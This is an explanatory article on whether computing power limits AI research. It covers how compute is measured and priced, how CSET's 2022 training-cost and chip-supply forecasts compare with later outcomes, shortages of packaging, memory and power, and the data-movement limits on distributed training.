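# Is computing power the bottleneck in AI research? The evidence, including what researchers say they need

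## What computing power is and what a bottleneck would mean

Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of calculation available for building and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training a model means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model's output fits example data. Running it means doing arithmetic with the finished numbers each time someone asks a question. Both take so much calculation that compute is one of the main inputs to AI research, along with data, algorithms and skilled people.

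Governments take a particular interest in compute because they can restrict or expand access to it. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives US researchers compute, data and related support. Much of the case for such policies rests on the idea that compute is the bottleneck in AI research, meaning that adding compute would speed up research more than adding anything else. Whether that is true depends on whose research is being considered and what "bottleneck" means.

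### What a GPU does

Most of the calculation happens on graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed them to draw images for computer games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic for many points on a screen at once. AI needs similar arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the core work of an AI model is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). A GPU suits this better than a computer's ordinary central processor because its many small cores carry out the same instruction on different numbers at every tick of the chip's clock.

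Since 2017, NVIDIA, which sells most AI chips, has added circuits to its GPUs specifically for matrix arithmetic. Each first-generation circuit could multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third in one clock cycle, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Other companies make comparable chips, such as Google's TPUs, and "GPU" can be used loosely to mean any of them.

### How people count compute

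The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines it as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part. A count of FLOP measures the size of a job. The similar term FLOPS means floating-point operations per second and measures a machine's speed. One teraFLOPS is a trillion operations per second, and one petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion.

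A petaFLOPS-day is the number of operations a machine does in one day at one petaFLOPS, or 10^15 operations per second. That comes to 8.64 × 10^19 operations (FLOP). OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), a comparison of well-known models, rounds this to 10^20 and likens the unit to the kilowatt-hour.

There are two ways to estimate such a number, and OpenAI used both on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the present wave of AI. The first is to count the arithmetic in the design. AlexNet's training went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times, at 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per picture. Each step is two operations, and the total then triples because training runs forward through the network and then backward to correct the parameters. The second is to start from the hardware. Two chips, each with a top speed of 1.58 teraFLOPS, ran for five to six days, and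 OpenAI assumed that they did useful work at about a third of that speed. Both methods give between 0.005 and 0.006 petaFLOPS-days, which is closer agreement than OpenAI needed, since it aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

Researchers more often track GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU of any model in use for one hour, so the same number of GPU-hours can represent different amounts of computation. Suppose two groups each report 1,000 GPU-hours. One uses NVIDIA's H100, from the generation released in 2022, which reaches about 989 teraFLOPS on 16-bit numbers. The other uses the newer B200, which SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists at 2,250. At top speed, the first group gets 41 petaFLOPS-days of work and the second gets 94. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs has doubled about every 1.4 years. At that rate, a five-year-old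 chip does roughly a tenth as much work in an hour as a new one.

A chip's speed also depends on the number format it uses. Formats differ in how many bits (zeros and ones) they use for each number, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes that longer formats are more precise but take more storage and compute. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Advertised speeds may also rest on different assumptions. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS for 16-bit numbers, twice the figure above. According to a footnote in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), the higher figure assumes "sparsity", a trick that works only when at least two of every four numbers are zero, and the speed is half as high without it. The B200's 2,250 doesn't assume sparsity, so comparing it with 1,979 makes the new chip look hardly faster when it is actually more than twice as fast.

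Then there is money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tie the measures together in one formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (top speed in FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100 percent, partly because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training. At 30 percent utilisation, an imaginary training run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s needs about 936,000 GPU-hours. It costs about $1.9 million at $2 per GPU-hour, which Epoch AI gives as the general price in 2024. At 15 percent utilisation, the same 10^24 FLOP takes twice as many GPU-hours and costs twice as much.

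Dollar figures can also mislead when comparing universities with companies. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resource Democratization* that researchers whose university already owns the machines may report a cost of "$0", and that cloud companies often give academics a discount. They therefore prefer GPU-hours, but acknowledge that academics may be using cheaper and slower GPUs, so neither measure is reliable on its own.

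### What the compute is for

Researchers use compute to run experiments. They try an idea on a small model, compare a few variants, and repeat the test on a larger model if the result looks good. A final training run produces the model a company releases. For a large language model, this run usually has two stages, described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large amount of text. Reinforcement learning then trains it to do things like solve science problems and write code. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests.

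AI companies use compute for experiments as well as for training and inference, though people often leave the experiments out. According to Denain and Wu, a company uses a good deal of compute before the final run begins, on tests at various scales, on synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from) and on models that it never releases. Experiments also waste more chip time than final runs do, because jobs fail, programmers stop to debug, and machines stand idle between runs. A dollar spent on experiments may therefore buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

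These uses overlap. Producing synthetic data is technically inference, though it serves research, and reinforcement learning also involves a lot of running the model. Epoch AI observes that official counts of training FLOP often leave out such work. Companies divide the uses differently again in their accounts. Epoch AI could not tell how OpenAI separated "training" from "research" in its 2024 spending, so it had to add the two together.

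One chip can often do any of these jobs, so it matters which use a figure covers. A developer's researchers may be short of GPUs because the developer decided to use more of them to serve customers. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company hosts a developer's model, the developer may be unable to reassign those chips to research. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what each large developer uses instead of what it owns. It converts different types of chips into "H100-equivalents" to add them up. Outsiders still know little about how a company divides its chips among the three uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publicly report three things, including compute allocation.

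### When a constraint binds

A binding constraint is the input on which an extra dollar would raise research output most. In an invented example, two laboratories each receive an extra $100,000 to spend on part of an engineer's time, a new dataset, or GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the money would buy 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run a server with eight H100s for eight to nine months. Laboratory A works on robots, and its GPUs stand idle most weekends because nobody has had time to prepare the next experiment. Laboratory B studies language models, and its finished code waits two weeks in a queue for GPUs. The table shows how many extra studies each could complete in a year.

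| Use of the extra $100,000 | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 3 | 1 |
| Dataset | 2 | 1 |
| GPU time | 1 | 4 |

Laboratory B's bottleneck is compute, while laboratory A's is engineering. But if asked whether more compute would be useful, the head of laboratory A could still honestly say yes, because it would allow one more study a year.

"Compute is what limits me" is a stronger claim than "I would like more compute." Hardly any researcher would turn down free GPUs, but the stronger claim means that the same money would do less good anywhere else. In a survey for Georgetown University, Gelles and colleagues asked AI researchers in the United States about both. They had respondents rate the importance of compute, data and talent separately, so a respondent could call all three extremely important. They also asked respondents to name the first thing they would buy if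 a project's budget doubled, which forced a choice.

The bottleneck can also change. Once laboratory A has hired its engineer, experiments may pile up and GPU time may become the best use of the next $100,000, because each input is less useful without the others. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes that ideas stay untested when researchers lack chips, and that chips are of little use without a good experiment to run on them. The bottleneck therefore depends on the laboratory and the time, and a large enough grant can change it.

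The definition works less well for research that can't be done in small increments. For an academic who wants to carry out the $1.9 million training run from the earlier example, an extra $100,000 would buy about a twentieth of the run, which is not much use. By the test above, compute adds nothing for this person, even though its price is what prevents the project. The size of the increment therefore has to fit the project. People in this position may also have given up on such projects long ago and no longer think of themselves as short of compute.

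### Three claims that the debate runs together

When people argue about whether compute is the bottleneck, they may be defending or attacking any of these:

- (a) Growth in the largest training runs will stall.
- (b) Compute limits the research of frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models.
- (c) Compute limits the ordinary AI researcher.

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls compute "a major bottleneck for AI" and compares it to oil and to steel production capacity, as something scarce, concentrated in few hands and open to control. The argument is mostly about (b). IAPS says more efficient algorithms do not weaken this argument, because companies use the savings to train larger models and serve more people, and because no company working towards advanced AI has ever had "enough" compute.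 That last point alone shows only that companies want more. Establishing (b) would also require showing that they gain less from spending the money on people or data.

Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have argued for (a) and against (c). CSET's 2022 brief *AI and Compute* argues that cost, chip supply and the difficulty of passing data among many processors would soon slow the growth of the largest training runs. Progress would then have to come more from better algorithms, and so from skilled people. CSET later added that talent is probably the bigger constraint for most AI researchers. CSET analyst Musser wrote that policy proposals should suit the whole field, and that a few prominent language models are an "anomalous" part of it.

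IAPS and CSET disagree less than it appears, because IAPS is mainly concerned with the largest companies and CSET mainly with everyone else. Claim (b) can be true even if (c) is false. Claim (a) doesn't count against (b) either, because if a chip shortage stops the largest runs from growing, frontier developers are shorter of compute than before. Claim (c) covers two rather different groups, so an average over both may not describe either. Academics who work on large models want compute on a roughly industrial scale but have university budgets, while much of the rest of the field gets by with a few GPUs.

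No single kind of evidence can test all of this. Forecasts of cost and chip supply are relevant to (a), and so are engineering studies of how many chips can usefully work on one model. They can show that a trend cannot continue unchanged, but not that research suffers when it changes. Rental prices and company accounts are more informative about (b), though both can mislead. A high rental price means that buyers want more chips than are available, but they may want them for inference. A company's total spending on compute, however large, doesn't show what the next dollar would add. Economic models and experiments address that question directly by estimating how far extra researchers or better algorithms can substitute for chips.

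For (c), one can survey researchers. Surveys reach people whose needs aren't reflected in market prices, but the results depend on who answers and on whether they are asked what they want or what they would choose. Publication records avoid that difficulty because they show what researchers at different institutions did and sometimes how much compute they used, but they omit projects that nobody could afford to start.

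## Forecasts from training costs and chip supply

In a 2022 brief for CSET, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser estimated how long the largest training runs could keep growing at the pace of the 2010s. They projected the growth in training compute forward and looked for the dates at which the cost or the number of chips needed would become impossible. Nearly all of those dates have passed, so the forecast can now be compared with what happened.

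### The cost extrapolation

The growth rate came from OpenAI's 2018 analysis, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years, roughly as fast as single chips improved.

CSET based its price on Google's TPU v3, one of the cheapest AI chips for its performance. At top speed, the chip took 57 hours to do one petaFLOPS-day of computation, at a cost of about $450. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, which comes to about $1.65 million. CSET deliberately kept this figure low by assuming 100 percent utilisation, and thought that another estimate, $4.6 million, was closer to the actual cost. A higher price would have made the forecast dates earlier.

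GPT-3 was already below the trend line, on which the largest model would have used 20,000 petaFLOPS-days in mid-2020 and just over a million at the end of 2021. At $450 per petaFLOPS-day, the 2021 model would have cost more than $450 million. On the same trend, the cost of one model would pass that of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), in October 2022, and that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023. In October 2024 it would pass the cost of a year of the Apollo programme, about $450 billion at the programme's old share of the economy. By June 2026, a single training run would cost more than the US gross domestic product (GDP).

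Falling compute prices would only slightly delay the date when training costs reach GDP. If compute per dollar doubles every four years, the date moves from June to November 2026. If it doubles every two years, the date moves to May 2027. The delay is short because each halving of the price offsets only one doubling of the compute used, which takes 3.4 months on this trend.

CSET concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and had perhaps already broken. It forecast that growth would continue at a slower pace.

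### The chip-supply estimate

CSET also estimated how many chips were available, since a shortage could limit training even when the budget was large enough. NVIDIA was selling about 75 million GPUs a year, most of them for games and personal computers. Data centres brought in 37 percent of its revenue. If they also took 37 percent of the chips, they received about 28 million a year. NVIDIA reportedly had 80 percent of the data-centre market, so the total from all makers would be roughly 35 million. CSET knew that this was probably too high, because data-centre chips cost more than gaming chips, so the same revenue represents fewer of them.

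If these chips last three years, about 105 million would be in service at once. CSET assumed that each would run continuously at 163 teraFLOPS, a speed engineers had measured on NVIDIA's A100. Together they could do about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP in three years, and the trend line reaches that level in December 2025. Training a single model would then take every GPU in every data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips would have delayed that date by only a year.

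CSET greatly overestimated the number of chips but underestimated their speed, and the two errors largely cancelled out. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips in total by late 2025, fewer than CSET expected in a single year. But the chips were much faster than CSET assumed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. At 989 teraFLOPS each, their total speed is almost exactly that of CSET's 105 million slower chips. However, 989 teraFLOPS is a top speed, while CSET used a working speed. At 30 percent utilisation, the real stock does about a third of the work that CSET allowed for, which shifts the forecast date by about six months on a trend that doubles every 3.4 months.

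### How the forecast did

Training compute has grown more slowly than the trend line projected. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. The trend line assumes 11.5-fold growth, so the gap widens every year. In the table, the trend-line figures after 2021 start from CSET's figure of one million petaFLOPS-days and grow 11.5-fold a year, and the figures for actual models after GPT-3 are Epoch AI's estimates.

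| Model | Date | Trend line (petaFLOPS-days) | Actual (petaFLOPS-days) | Trend line ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 20,000 | 3,600 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 19 million | 230,000 | 80 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 110 million | 580,000 | 190 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.2 billion | 5.8 million | 900 |

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and was still the largest known training run in September 2026. The trend line was at about a thousand times that amount when Grok 4 came out, and it reaches more than 30,000 times that amount by the end of 2026.

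CSET was right that the trend could not last, and it had probably ended before the brief appeared. Epoch AI examined models released up to May 2024 and found that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. Lohn found a similar slowdown in Epoch AI's data in 2023. The choice of models may explain part of the earlier pace. OpenAI's comparison ended with AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing system that used most of its compute to simulate games. Epoch AI excludes it as an outlier that distorts the trend. Epoch AI also suggests, without much confidence, that developers before 2018 were using far less compute than they could easily get, so they could increase their use quickly until their runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and required large dedicated clusters of chips.

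CSET tested how errors in the price of compute and the number of chips would affect its forecast, and neither moved the dates much. It did not test the growth rate of compute, which matters far more. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year from GPT-3, starting at the $4.6 million estimate, while compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, as it has across recent generations of chips. The cost of a training run then reaches US GDP in the early 2030s rather than in 2026 or 2027. Fivefold growth can't continue forever either, but it leaves several more years in which buying more compute is a workable strategy.

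Several of the brief's other judgements were accurate. CSET thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as on the search for the Higgs boson, and no known training run has cost nearly that much. Grok 4's training compute would cost a little under $1 billion, assuming H100s at $2 per GPU-hour and 30 percent utilisation. CSET also estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days of compute and cost about $200 million. The real GPT-4 used about half that much compute.

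CSET was less accurate about prices. It wrote that the price of a calculation had not fallen since 2017 and that chipmakers had little left to gain from shorter, less precise numbers. But number formats kept shrinking, from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI dates the end of the easy gains to 2025. NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the company's best chip of 2016.

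CSET also underestimated what private companies would pay. It estimated that a model needing 83,000 GPUs for a year would cost over $2 billion, which it described as "well within the budgetary capacity of a nation-state." Within three years, xAI had built its Colossus cluster with more than 100,000 H100s. The hardware for the cluster's second phase cost nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI. Traffic between processors, CSET's third reason to expect a slowdown, did not stop clusters of this size from training models.

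There are signs that the compute used in single training runs is no longer growing as fast. The first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train is xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since 10^26 FLOP is about 1.2 million petaFLOPS-days, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more compute than CSET's trend line gave for the end of 2021 or soon after. Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that the word "most" allows for this.

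McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, which casts some doubt on recent growth rates too. The leading developers no longer publish their compute figures. According to Stanford HAI, Epoch AI estimates training compute from hardware or the model's design where it can, and otherwise may infer it from benchmark scores. Inferring it from scores overstates the compute used by developers that train unusually efficiently.

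McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to algorithms, roughly as CSET expected. But developers were spending heavily on both algorithms and compute, rather than turning to algorithms because they had run out of money for compute. They also put a lot of compute into experiments before a final training run. Grok 4's results suggest why those experiments matter. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model had used, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

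### Spending and the world's stock of chips

The cost of training runs is therefore a poor measure of total spending. From July to September 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

Large cloud and internet companies provide most of the construction money. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a May report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that such spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The annual total is now well above CSET's figure for a year of Apollo spending. But CSET was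 considering the cost of a single model, while this money pays for buildings, power equipment and chips that serve many models and customers.

The world's stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Stanford HAI's figures. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had grown 2.6-fold over the previous year. Both rates are below the fivefold annual growth in compute used for frontier training runs. Developers made up part of the difference by training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, and says growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

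The leading developers have also taken a bigger share of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI thinks the total was probably under half even with Google's and Meta's AI laboratories included. That share can still grow, but not indefinitely. A hypothetical developer with a tenth of the world's compute, whose needs grow fourfold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold, would need every AI chip in the world in a little over five years. This is CSET's supply argument with slower growth rates, and events have not yet contradicted this version. Once the leading developers have taken most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as factories produce more.

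### Packaging and wafers

CNAS writes that developers most often lacked electricity for their data centres in 2024 and 2025, and chips in 2026. It draws partly on statements by chief executives, who have reasons to tell investors that demand exceeds supply. But memory prices have risen sharply and factories are running at full capacity, so the shortage is real.

An AI chip consists of a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of fast memory beside it. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the logic dies and joins them to the memory on a single base. This joining step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's process for it is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

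In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and fast memory, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced logic production. Epoch AI infers that packaging and memory limited AI chip production that year, while logic did not. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which relays a Taiwanese news report, gives an estimate of 130,000 for the end of 2026 and a target of 260,000 by 2028. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) cites market talk of 200,000 or more in 2027.

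If the 2026 estimate is right, capacity has grown about ninefold in three years, and customers still want more. After TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, was asked about packaging at the company's July results, Wang (2026) carried the headline *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Two months later, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that packaging was still in short supply, along with TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes.

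Logic wafers were easier to get when AI used only a small share of them, because AI companies could outbid phone makers for production slots. AI chip output has since grown so fast that some production lines have little capacity left for AI companies to win from other buyers. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest AI chips, ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025. CNAS reports that they have run near or above 100 percent since the end of that year, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028.

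### Memory

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks layers of ordinary memory so data can move in and out quickly. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make it in quantity. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, from spring 2026, reports that all three had already sold most of their supply for the year.

HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so every factory line that switches to HBM removes a lot of memory from the market for phones and computers. Some memory prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025, according to CNAS. In May 2026, analysts expected the shortage to shrink that year's PC market by 11 percent and smartphone market by 13 percent.

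The shortage affects large AI companies too. Meta decided to keep some of its older data centres running longer than planned because it could not buy new servers fast enough. CNAS reports that AI now accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built. Chipmakers therefore can't get much more memory for AI by taking it from other buyers, as they could when AI made up a small share of demand, and have to wait for new factories.

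### Electricity

One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave oven. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Chips do about 40 percent more work per watt each year, but companies install new ones faster than that, so total consumption keeps rising. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. One of the largest, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI.

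Companies disagree about whether power or chips limits them more, because they hold different contracts. Microsoft still named energy as its main worry in late 2025. OpenAI's executives said a few months later that their problem had shifted to chips. The two shortages also affect each other. CNAS points out that companies order fewer chips when they expect to lack power, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

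### Lead times

Even a company with unlimited money has to wait for computing infrastructure to be built. Epoch AI estimated how long this takes, from planning to use, at different levels of investment.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
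| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to lead times. Investors who are unsure of the returns will want to see how one step pays off before they fund the next, so longer lead times slow growth. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute and was expanding it about 2.2-fold a year. Simple extrapolation gave a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and including lead times moved the date to about 2035.

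That slowdown has not appeared yet. Epoch AI's latest figure for OpenAI's spending growth, threefold a year, is higher than the figure its forecast started from. Lead times can also shrink when a company hurries. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be about half as strong as it estimated.

The table also shows that these limits affect researchers very differently. The top row applies to a university group that rents a few dozen GPUs. The group can get them within days if it can pay, and a backlog at a chip factory affects it only through the rental price. The lower rows apply to the frontier developers, who can no longer get chips quickly with money alone.

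### How quickly shortages ease

High prices and waiting customers give chipmakers a reason to expand, which could eventually end the shortage, and they are expanding. TSMC announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on more capacity, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* It also plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona. Packaging capacity has expanded fastest because it depends mainly on equipment that suppliers can deliver in seven to nine months or a little longer. Making more logic and memory chips requires clean rooms, which take years to build.

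Manufacturers also hesitate to expand. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had set off the AI boom by then, and CNAS blames this caution for part of the present shortage. Chipmakers have lost money by expanding too fast before. In the shortage of 2021, which CSET cited as evidence that chips might run out, customers ordered twice over to be sure of getting something. Chipmakers expanded to meet these orders, but the extra demand didn't exist, and they were left with idle capacity and heavy losses. Cycles like this have reduced the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three. Wei has said that he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. An analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware says chipmakers fear that in seven or eight years they will be stuck with capacity they can't use.

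Wei told investors in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. The head of SK Hynix has said that the memory shortage could last until 2030. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that the amount of text people and programs ask models to process seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to process it. If that continues, supply could still be short when the new factories open. But weaker demand than expected could lead to another glut like the one that followed 2021, which would lower prices for the developers now waiting for chips.

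## The cost of moving data between processors

Even when a developer gets all the chips it wants, a thousand GPUs training one model do less than a thousand times the work of one, because each needs results from the others before it can continue. This was CSET's third reason to expect a slowdown. The loss depends on the cluster's interconnect (the links between chips and between servers) and on how engineers divide the training run.

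### Ways to split a training run

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A forward pass through the model's layers produces predictions. A backward pass then calculates each parameter's gradient, a number showing how changing that parameter would affect the error. The software uses the gradients to update the parameters, and the next step begins.

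The simplest way to divide this work is by data. Each chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The copies produce different gradients, so once per step, before updating the parameters, the chips have to average them in an exchange called an all-reduce. Each chip collects one slice of the gradients from all the others, averages it and sends the result back. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that each of N chips has to receive at least 2(N − 1)/N numbers per gradient, which is one number with two chips and almost two with a thousand. The traffic per chip therefore depends mostly on the size of the model and hardly at all on the amount of text.

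Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers also split them by layer. The first chip holds the first few layers and passes its output to a second chip, which holds the next few. This requires little traffic, only a few thousand numbers per token at each handover, but the last chip sits idle until the first text reaches it. To reduce the idle time, developers cut the batch into smaller pieces and feed them in one after another. With P chips and m pieces, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time. For eight chips, that is 88 percent with one piece and 18 percent with 32. A newer schedule removes the gaps by postponing some of the gradient calculations until a chip would otherwise be idle, but it needs about twice as much memory.

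Developers can also split a single layer, so that each chip does part of every matrix multiplication. The chips then have to combine their partial results at every layer, in both the forward and the backward pass. They can't easily do other work while they wait, because the next layer can't start without the combined result. Developers therefore usually split layers only among chips in the same server, where the links are much faster. In one cluster that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use as an illustration, data moves to and from each GPU at 600 gigabytes (GB) per second within a server and 50 GB per second between servers.

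A "mixture of experts" model contains many alternative blocks at each layer and sends each token through only one or a few of them. Developers can also divide this kind of model by putting the blocks on different chips and sending each token to the chips that hold the blocks it uses.

Large training runs combine several of these methods. CSET described Megatron-Turing, a 2021 language model with 530 billion parameters. One copy filled 280 GPUs, with its layers spread over 35 servers and each layer split among the eight GPUs of a server. The whole cluster had 4,480 GPUs and trained several copies at once on different data.

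### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 GPUs train a model with 7 billion parameters, splitting only the data among them. A full set of 16-bit (two-byte) gradients takes up 14 GB, so each GPU has to receive about 28 GB per step and send the same amount. This takes 0.56 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second, and 22.4 seconds over a link of 10 gigabits (1.25 GB) per second.

The calculation takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If each GPU processes 8,192 tokens per step, it does 6 × 7 billion × 8,192 = 3.4 × 10^14 operations. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed, this takes 0.86 seconds.

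| | 400-gigabit link | 10-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation per step | 0.86 s | 0.86 s |
| Exchange of gradients per step | 0.56 s | 22.4 s |
| Time spent calculating, if the exchange comes afterwards | 61% | 4% |
| Time spent calculating, if the two overlap fully | 100% | 4% |

On the slow network, the 1,000 GPUs do about as much work as 38 GPUs would if they never had to wait. On the fast network, they do as much as 600 to 1,000. A real cluster would fall within that range, because chips can begin sending the gradients for the last layers while still working on the earlier ones. The example assumes that each GPU has its own link, which sends and receives at full speed with no congestion. Congestion can slow a job down. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a job in a 512-GPU cluster can run two to three times slower on randomly assigned servers than on neighbouring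 ones.

Faster chips make the network matter more. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that trained language models on 128 H100s, measured 5.58 × 10^14 operations per second on each chip. At that speed, the calculation in the example would take 0.62 seconds, only slightly longer than the exchange on the fast link.

Giving each GPU more text per step would help, because the calculation would take longer while the exchange took the same time. But each GPU would have to process about 213,000 tokens per step to stay busy for 22.4 seconds, which makes a batch of 213 million tokens for the whole cluster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use four million tokens as a typical batch. Most of the extra calculation would be wasted, because beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, the averaged gradients are already accurate enough that more text per step adds little.

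Splitting each layer across GPUs would require even more traffic. Suppose groups of eight GPUs share each layer of the same model, which has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers. With 8,192 tokens per GPU as before, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives about 60 GB per GPU per step. Even a 400-gigabit link would need 1.2 seconds to carry this data, and little of the transfer could overlap with the calculation.

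### Measured utilisation

Engineers measure these losses with a strict form of utilisation, called model FLOP utilisation, which counts only necessary work:

utilisation = tokens per second × necessary FLOP per token ÷ (number of chips × top speed of one chip)

The word "necessary" matters because chips sometimes discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. NVIDIA (2026) explains that an older measure counted this repeated work, so it could rise without training getting any faster. Reading from memory can also lower utilisation, separately from any network delays. When researchers timed the training of BERT, an early language model from Google, matrix multiplication made up 99.8 percent of the operations but only 61 percent of the time. The rest of the time went to steps that involve little arithmetic but a lot of reading from memory.

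The best large training runs use about 40 percent of their processors' peak computing speed, or a little more. Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model trained on 6,144 TPUs, reached 46 percent. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43 percent on H100 clusters, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026).

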